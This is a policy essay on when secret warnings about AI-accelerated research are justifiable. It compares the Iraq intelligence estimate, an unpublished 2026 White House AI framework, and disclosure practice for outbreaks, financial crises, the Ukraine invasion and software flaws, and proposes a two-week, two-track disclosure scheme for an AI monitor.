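Some policies that citizens want can't work if officials disclose them, yet citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, examined this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Officials could reveal the secret later, but by then it may be too late to change anything. They could describe the policy in general and hide the particulars, but citizens might object to those particulars. Thompson concluded that secrecy is justifiable only if officials actually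 justify it in a process that is not itself secret. Under this requirement, which he called second-order publicity, citizens may not know the secret, but they know that it exists and can judge the decision to keep it.

In practice, an official can apply Kant's test alone and will often conclude that the public would have agreed, but Thompson's version requires the official to ask the public.

### The Iraq weapons intelligence

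Even if citizens approve of keeping evidence secret, the secrecy can serve them badly, because the evidence may be wrong and outsiders cannot find the mistake. In early October 2002, American intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of more than 90 pages on Iraq's weapons and published a much shorter version. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American-led search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

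The nuclear case against Iraq rested partly on its attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The classified estimate identified both dissenters, but the public version attributed this view only to "some" specialists, so readers could not tell that these included the government's centrifuge experts. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had also dropped many of the phrases, such as "we judge", that marked conclusions as opinions.

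Outside experts did better when they got the evidence. In October 2002 American officials obtained copies of documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The IAEA received them four months later, in early February 2003. On 7 March, 13 days before the invasion of Iraq began, it told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic, partly because names and dates in them did not match Niger's officials.

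Secrecy was only one cause of the failure. A presidential commission in 2005 also blamed poor sources and analysts who treated their assumptions as evidence, and several foreign services had reached conclusions similar to the analysts'. Experts inside government made the right objection about the tubes despite the secrecy, but voters didn't hear it. Secrecy also delayed the outside check that exposed the Niger documents.

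A minister who hears in confidence that AI research has doubled in speed could be in the same position as a reader of the 2002 public version. Because METR published its estimate, outsiders could point out that a slow baseline inflates the figure. A confidential briefing needs to include such objections and explain what the objectors know. The monitor should also show the evidence to at least one competent critic who had no part in producing it.

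### The White House's unpublished framework

In 2026 the US government set up a secret arrangement with AI companies and gave the public little chance to judge the reasons for the secrecy. The executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, concerns AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not AI acceleration. But a developer that wanted to show the government an unreleased model would probably use the channel the order created.

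Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, subject to nondisclosure terms. The order does not classify the framework, and it rules out compulsory licensing.

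*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 3 August the White House announced that its AI model evaluation framework was complete, but would not describe the contents or name those who had seen them. An official argued that the government need not share something with everyone just because it is unclassified. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework the next day with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

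*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two defences of the secrecy, national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

Chilson's distinction passes the publicity test. Publishing the benchmark would defeat its purpose, because a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold, but publishing the rest would have served the purpose. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that companies left out of the meeting might not volunteer, because they knew too little about what they would be joining. Meanwhile, officials told companies that they planned a public event to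 promote the framework.

Lawmakers complained mainly that the government's oversight of AI models was secretive and unpredictable. On 4 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee, wrote to the administration (full letter in Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators accepted that the June order against Anthropic's models might have addressed a real security concern. But they argued that even a justified intervention does harm when its standards are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", partly because customers who fear losing access may turn to Chinese models. They also said that an administration using powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress fully informed. They asked who makes the decisions, how a company can appeal, and how officials record their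 informal requests for changes to a model.

Twenty-eight organisations from left and right asked the president in September to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They accepted that officials might withhold some portions, but wanted the standards, structure and operating details made public. They also argued that if only the largest developers know the rules, smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage.

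According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and it was unclear whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on such sharing. In November, an Associated Press report published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office. If evidence of AI acceleration took that route, political staff could influence what Congress heard about it, and the informal arrangement might leave little record of their influence.

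### Telling only the home government

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises or grows because of AI-accelerated research. This is one of the paper's four recommendations. The paper drew on a two-day workshop of 20 experts, and the writing team included researchers at American safety organisations and at Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

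The reason is what they call adaptation lag. Defences take time to build, so a government needs enough time between learning of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless users. When they wrote, the American and British institutes tested models only before public release and could not track those that companies used internally. They suggest continuous testing of internal models, interviews or surveys of technical staff, and new legal powers to intervene quickly.

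Under the proposal, developers should have the practice in place by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with the help of only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. A doubling in the pace of research would not meet this threshold, since the duty, like California's, depends on the danger rather than the acceleration.

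Anyone can read the proposal and dispute it, so it meets Thompson's demand at the level of the general rule. But the reason it gives, adaptation lag, supports early warning but not exclusive warning, because the lag affects every country, including those where no AI developer is based.

Disclosure to home governments also leaves each of the two leading powers unsure what the other has been told, like two developers briefed separately. Washington might learn from American developers that the danger is real without knowing whether Beijing has heard the same from Chinese ones. Progress in the two countries tends to go together, so each government could guess, but it couldn't be sure. A duty to tell the other government that a report exists, without revealing its contents, would remove much of the doubt.

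### Making secrecy answerable

Legislators can hear secrets on behalf of voters. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The five senators also asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. This format is useful because officials who write both must decide line by line what needs protection.

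Access to secret evidence achieves little by itself. Members of Congress could read the full 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq in secure rooms before they voted to authorise force, but The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. Legislators who do attend briefings may also need expert help. In July 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller told the vice-president in a handwritten letter that he felt unable to evaluate it, since secrecy rules stopped him from consulting staff or lawyers. Similarly, a legislator who hears that an index has climbed 1.9 times as fast as before needs someone present who can ask about the baseline. Legislators must also be willing to act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a September meeting after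 which the Speaker of the House pledged "steady hands" but no legislation.

Independent auditors could supply the expertise. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, compares AI developers to a supermarket chain that must publish its accounts but has no auditor. It proposes private bodies, under federal oversight, that would check developers' safety claims and report both publicly and privately. It also lists risks, including capture by the industry and box-ticking. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies agreed in September to a White House plan for independent audits. Because the commitment is only morally binding, a company could back out when an audit became inconvenient.

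Publishing the fact that a briefing took place is the easiest remedy and the closest to what Thompson asked for. A public log entry could give the date, recipients, subject, reason for secrecy, approving official and date on which the secrecy ends. Such a log would have shown whether the European Commission heard about OpenAI's wiki incident before or after the press did. However, an unscheduled entry would cause alarm without giving any detail, and if a monitor works with only one developer, the entry reveals the source. Regular briefings reduce the alarm, and waiting a few weeks to publish the log would make it harder to connect an entry with a company.

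Fixed release dates address the most common abuse of secrecy, which is promising to disclose evidence later and then never doing so, or doing so only after the decision. The White House declassified parts of the Iraq intelligence estimate, including the State Department's dissent, in July 2003, four months after the invasion. If officials had been required to publish the dissent before Congress voted to authorize the war, Congress and the public could have weighed it. With a fixed date, anyone who wants to postpone publication must give a public reason, and a developer can't time the news to suit a share sale.

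How long a warning should stay secret depends on the pace of research. If 90 days seemed acceptable at the old pace, a monitor that finds research going twice as fast should cut the delay to 45 days, or the same delay will hide twice as much progress. The publication date may also fall in the middle of delicate negotiations between governments. The rules could allow one extension for that case, granted by someone other than the monitor or the developer.

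None of this helps if the briefing is false or incomplete. Only insiders can then say so, and they take a risk if they do. Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador whom the CIA had sent to Niger to look into the uranium report, publicly disputed it in July 2003. Eight days later a newspaper columnist revealed that Wilson's wife worked for the CIA, which he had learned from administration officials. California protects some AI employees who report a serious danger, but the law may not cover someone who reports only that research has doubled in speed. Legislators could extend the protection to reports of acceleration and name an office with technical staff to receive them.

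That office would have to check what insiders told it, because they can be sincere and still be wrong by a wide margin. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up far above METR's estimate for the company's models.

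## How do other warning systems combine the two, and what could AI monitors copy?

People who warn of epidemics, financial crises, invasions and software flaws have made very different choices about whom to tell first, how long to keep the warning confidential, and what to tell the public.

### Outbreaks

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, a state has 48 hours to assess an unusual health event and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). It must also answer WHO's questions within 24 hours, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*.

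WHO shares what it learns through a closed channel and an open one. The closed channel is the Event Information Site, which *Global public health intelligence* describes as accessible only to each state's designated contact office, authorised WHO staff and some international organisations. A posting describes the event and gives WHO's risk assessment and advice. The open channel is Disease Outbreak News, where WHO published 2,789 reports between 1996 and 2019, according to *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*.

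The closed site is widely accessible and usually fast. In June 2020, 109 people from all 35 states in the Americas had logins, according to PAHO (2020), WHO's regional office there. When China notified WHO of a new bird flu, H7N9, on 1 April 2013, WHO posted the news on the site the same day. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* found a median delay of 1.62 days between a report and its posting in the Western Pacific.

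WHO used both channels at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak. It asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and got an answer on 3 January, a day later than the treaty allows. On 5 January it posted a detailed notice for governments and published its first outbreak report. Governments got the information barely before the public did, and there is no sign that this did any harm.

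The content of the public messages was a bigger problem than their timing. On 12 January, WHO's *Novel Coronavirus* (2020) said the organisation was "reassured of the quality of the ongoing investigations". Recordings of internal meetings, which the Associated Press reported on that June, show WHO officials complaining in the same period that China was sharing too little data. On 20 January, Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. WHO couldn't inspect Wuhan without Beijing's consent, which probably explains the praise. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to see next quarter's data will be under the same pressure to sound reassuring.

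WHO's formal alarm also had only one level. Its emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. According to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), several members thought it too early to declare an international emergency because of the alarm's "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee suggested adding an intermediate level. WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had cases. Many governments still did little, and the independent panel that reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month.

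### Financial crises

After the 2008 financial crash, the G20 asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to look for unlikely events that could do great damage. They present the results twice a year in the Early Warning Exercise.

The IMF publishes how its early warning exercise works but keeps the findings confidential, so that officials will speak candidly and nobody will mistake a remote danger for the IMF's main forecast (IMF 2010). Each of the 24 groups of countries on its board can send two people to the briefing, and they receive nothing in writing. The United States is a group by itself and so has two places, while one African group shares two places among more than 20 countries.

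For *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance* (2018), a paper for the IMF's own evaluation office, Zettelmeyer read the scripts of the presentations from 2013 to 2017 and found that they were often ahead of the IMF's public reports. In April 2013, for example, the exercise warned that emerging economies could be hurt if the United States mishandled its exit from easy money. The IMF's public report on financial stability that month did not list this among the key risks. In May, the chairman of the Federal Reserve suggested that the bank might slow its bond purchases, and investors pulled money out of emerging markets.

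The warning was good, though the exercise had treated the danger as medium-term. But Zettelmeyer found that policymakers who had not been in the room were rarely briefed afterwards. A finance minister could be warned in April that capital might suddenly leave without the officials who managed the country's reserves ever being told. Jean-Pierre Landau, a French central banker, told a seminar at the time of an early presentation in Istanbul that leaders had to make "the explicit social choice" between acting too early and too late, according to GlobalCapital. The 48 people who hear the warning are poorly placed to make that choice for a society, because they are not allowed to repeat what they heard.

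The Board has also become a channel for news about AI. In May 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic for a briefing on the weaknesses that Mythos had exposed in the financial system, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*. If a warning about AI research went through the Board, it would reach finance ministries and central banks, which can do little about such research.

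### The invasion of Ukraine

In autumn 2021 American and British intelligence services concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They normally share their most sensitive material with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This time they also shared a great deal of it with France, Germany and European Union leaders, Stars and Stripes (2022) reported.

American officials went public within weeks. In early December they described to The Washington Post a Russian plan for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. They and the British kept releasing findings until Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. One aim was to convince doubters in allied capitals and in Kyiv, which NDU Press (2023) judged arguably the most successful part of the effort.

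Some allies doubted the warning until the end, although they had much of the evidence. Russia hardly hid its troops, but Putin's intentions were hard to read (The Intercept, 2022). France's chief of defence staff said afterwards that French analysts had thought a conquest would do Russia too much harm and that Russia had other options. A German official told the Financial Times that Berlin agreed Russia had everything in place to invade. Germany had put great effort into diplomacy and was reluctant to believe that Putin would abandon it. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

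The doubters may have been reasoning soundly. Suppose Russia would always mass troops like this before an invasion, and would do so half the time if it only wanted concessions. Then an ally that had put the chance of invasion at 50% should raise it to 67%, but one that had put it at 10% should raise it only to 18%. Evidence of Putin's plans could have raised the second ally's estimate much more, but the US couldn't show how it had obtained that evidence, and allies remembered its mistaken intelligence on Iraq.

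The warnings did not stop the invasion, but they gave governments time to prepare the sanctions they imposed within days of it. The warnings also did harm in Ukraine, where President Zelensky complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy.

Evidence of AI acceleration can similarly be divided into measurements and forecasts. A measured doubling in the pace of research is like the troop count, and recipients can accept it while disagreeing about whether it will compound. A monitor should report the measurement and the forecast separately, with the evidence for each, so that a government that doubts the forecast doesn't also reject the measurement.

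### Software flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes after a fixed delay. According to Anthropic, the convention is to wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. The delay gives the maker time to repair the program, and the deadline stops it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, added a public notice in July 2025. Within a week of telling a maker about a flaw, the team publishes the names of the maker and product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out. Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about this in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. Customers learn that a problem exists without learning how bad it is, and Google competes with many of the companies it names. But the notice lets everyone see how long the maker has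 left.

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave chosen partners its Mythos model, strained these customs. At first partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, a rule some had requested because they feared becoming targets. In May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, other companies and the public, under the usual rules for disclosing flaws. The change came as Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others", according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* noted that the 40 to 50 organisations inside would still see the findings before others.

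Private reports then arrived faster than maintainers could act on them. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 had been fixed. In May, serious flaws had taken two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers were already asking the company to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and examined 34. He wrote that 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities, in a post quoted in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

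Outsiders had trouble judging the programme even with a public dashboard. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen answered in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can see only the open-source part, so fixes that partners such as Microsoft make in their own products don't appear. In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was withholding details and asking for trust.

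The ledger itself is worth copying. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, like the one suggested earlier for confidential briefings, and reveals the details when the waiting period ends. But the fingerprint doesn't guarantee that the details will be published on time. In June, VulnCheck found ten flaws that Anthropic still had not revealed after its own 90-day deadline.

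AI is also making the private period less useful. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argued that attackers don't have to wait for an announcement when they can ask their own model to find the same flaw. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy made the related point that AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut its default delay to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A maker working on a fix can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

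### What a head start is worth

| | First to hear | Lead over the public | Who decides on publication | Do the private and public messages agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks | All member states | Hours, in January 2020 | WHO | Staff had doubts that the public notice left out |
| Financial crises | Up to 48 officials | No end date | The IMF and the Board, which do not publish | The private one raised risks earlier |
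| Ukraine | Close allies, then others | A few weeks | The governments that owned the intelligence | Broadly, without the sources |
| Software flaws | The program's maker | 90 days, soon 30 or 45 | The finder, under a published rule | Yes, with details added later |

The value of more advance notice depends on what the people briefed first can do with it. A software maker can write a fix, and allied governments could draft sanctions. But six months' notice is of little use to a central banker who can't tell the staff, and 90 days doesn't help maintainers much if they have thousands of unread reports.

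The software rule has an advantage over the other three because the finder chooses the date before knowing how awkward the news will be. WHO and the IMF decide case by case, under pressure from the states concerned. Britain's Prime Minister published the AI Security Institute's November letter quickly, but nothing obliged him to.

### Informing recipients in turn

All four systems can notify some recipients before others, and economists have worked out when that helps a sender persuade. Khantadze, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Persuasion with Multiple Actions*, compare a sender who issues one public message with one who issues several and lets a different recipient act after each. In their model, the sender commits to its rule beforehand, recipients don't care what the others do, and nobody can undo an action.

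Suppose acceleration is real in 60 of 120 cases. Government A acts if it thinks the chance of acceleration is at least 0.6, and government B acts if it thinks the chance is at least 0.8. With a single public message, the monitor prompts the most action by warning in all 60 real cases and 15 of the others. Its warnings are then right 60 times out of 75, or 0.8, which is enough for both governments to act. Each acts 75 times, for a total of 150 actions.

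If the monitor makes two public announcements, it first issues a weaker warning in the 60 real cases and 40 others, and A acts in all 100. It then confirms the warning in 75 of those cases and withdraws it in the other 25. B acts in the 75, which brings the total to 175 actions. Private messages could not produce a higher total, and with public announcements there is no secret to leak.

Khantadze and colleagues prove that whenever private messages would beat a single public message, informing recipients in turn also beats it, though not always by as much. Suppose two developers have different home governments and exactly one developer is accelerating. Each government will inspect its own developer if it is at least 80% sure that developer is accelerating. Over 32 cases, a single public message produces 32 inspections, informing the governments in a fixed order produces 37, and private messages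 could produce 40. If the monitor can also decide as it goes which government to approach next, informing them in turn produces 40 too.

In the example with A and B, the gain comes from 25 extra actions in which A acts on a warning that the monitor soon withdraws, and A would not tolerate this for long.

A truthful version is possible in the earlier case of the vague and exact reports. A monitor could announce that acceleration is "moderate or severe", wait for developer A to slow down, and then publish the exact figure, so that developer B also slows down if acceleration is severe. This gets all 70 slowdowns without keeping B's report from A, as the earlier scheme had to. But A gains 5 by acting on the vague report and would gain 20 by waiting for the exact one, so it will wait if it can. The scheme works only if A can neither postpone nor reverse its decision, and a developer can usually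 restart a paused project.

Persuasion is therefore a weak reason to tell people one after another. In the model, no recipient cares whether another slows down, so it also leaves out the main attraction of giving some recipients a head start in the case of AI.

### A two-track scheme for AI acceleration

A monitor could combine the better parts of these systems and publish about two weeks after its first briefing. Before that briefing, the developers whose data the monitor used would check the draft. They could correct mistakes and have the monitor move sensitive methods into a confidential annex, but they could not change the finding.

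| Day | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Briefs the governments that host frontier developers, and those developers, together or with a list of everyone present |
| 8 | Posts the same finding for every state on a closed website |
| 15 | Publishes the finding, the dates and recipients of the briefings, and a fingerprint of the annex |

A week's lead before publication is too short to negotiate a slowdown, but it gives Washington and Beijing time to learn that they both know, open a line of communication and perhaps propose terms. Even if research is moving at twice its former pace, a two-week delay seems acceptable. A longer lead would mainly help the states that are already ahead.

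Judging by WHO's site, the step on day 8 seems practical. Nearly every state already runs a contact office for outbreaks, and a similar office for AI would need a few people with logins and somebody who can explain the finding to ministers. One of the 190 or so recipients will probably leak the text, but that matters little because it is published a week later.

The public text should be word for word the main part of what governments received, so that nobody wonders whether the private version was more alarming. It should give the estimate, the range, the main objections and a level on a graded scale, so that a committee has options between declaring an emergency and declaring nothing. Publishing the measurement does not have to reveal much. In April 2026, *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from two British ministers (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), published the AI Security Institute's estimate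 that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Businesses could act on that estimate without seeing the tests.

Equal access to the annex is the hardest part. With 193 recipients a leak would be practically certain, so the annex can't go on the website. Instead, every state could send an expert to read it in a secure room on the same terms. Countries without such experts could ask the network of testing institutes to lend one. But developers would then include only what they would let a rival power's officials read, which may be very little. METR's arrangement with Anthropic offers a partial solution, in which a few independent readers see everything and state publicly whether the finding depends on something that others cannot see.

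The publication date has to bind the monitor too. Anthropic set its own deadlines for software flaws, tracked them itself and missed some, and the only penalty was a blog post from a security firm. A stronger safeguard would be an outside body that holds a copy of the finding and publishes it on day 15 unless it agrees to the one permitted extension. No developer has agreed to anything like this, and any developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to share data, so the scheme probably needs either a law or a government willing to make access a condition of its contracts.

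### Where the comparisons fail

A software vendor can patch a flaw itself, and publication then does little harm to customers who have updated. But no single recipient of a warning about AI acceleration can fix the problem. A developer that slows down alone falls behind, and a government that restricts its own laboratories may only move the work elsewhere. A monitor that kept its warning confidential until the problem was solved would therefore never publish it. For the same reason, a publication deadline, which in software puts pressure on one company, would spread that pressure over dozens of governments and developers, each of which could blame the others.

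Secrecy may also gain less time than it does in software. A developer whose own research has sped up doesn't need a leaked briefing to learn that this is possible, much as Valsorda's attackers don't need the announcement. But it doesn't know how far its competitors have got, and that is the part of a finding most likely to start a race. AI differs from an epidemic in this respect, because developers may react to a published finding, while a virus does not react to a report in Disease Outbreak News.

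Outsiders could check the other warnings in ways that they can't check a warning about AI acceleration. Laboratories everywhere could test for the coronavirus after Chinese scientists published its genome in January 2020. Commercial satellites photographed Russia's tanks, and anyone with a copy of a program can try to reproduce a reported flaw. The American and British governments were also warning about Russia's conduct, not their own, whereas the best evidence of AI acceleration comes from the companies causing it.

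Russia's invasion settled the argument in a single day, and the allies that had doubted the warnings had to admit it. No single event would settle an argument about AI acceleration. If research compounds, sceptics can keep attributing each quarter's gain to something else, and if it levels off, a monitor can keep saying that the danger lies ahead. A monitor could make its warnings easier to judge by publishing, with each finding, a forecast of the same measurements three and six months later.
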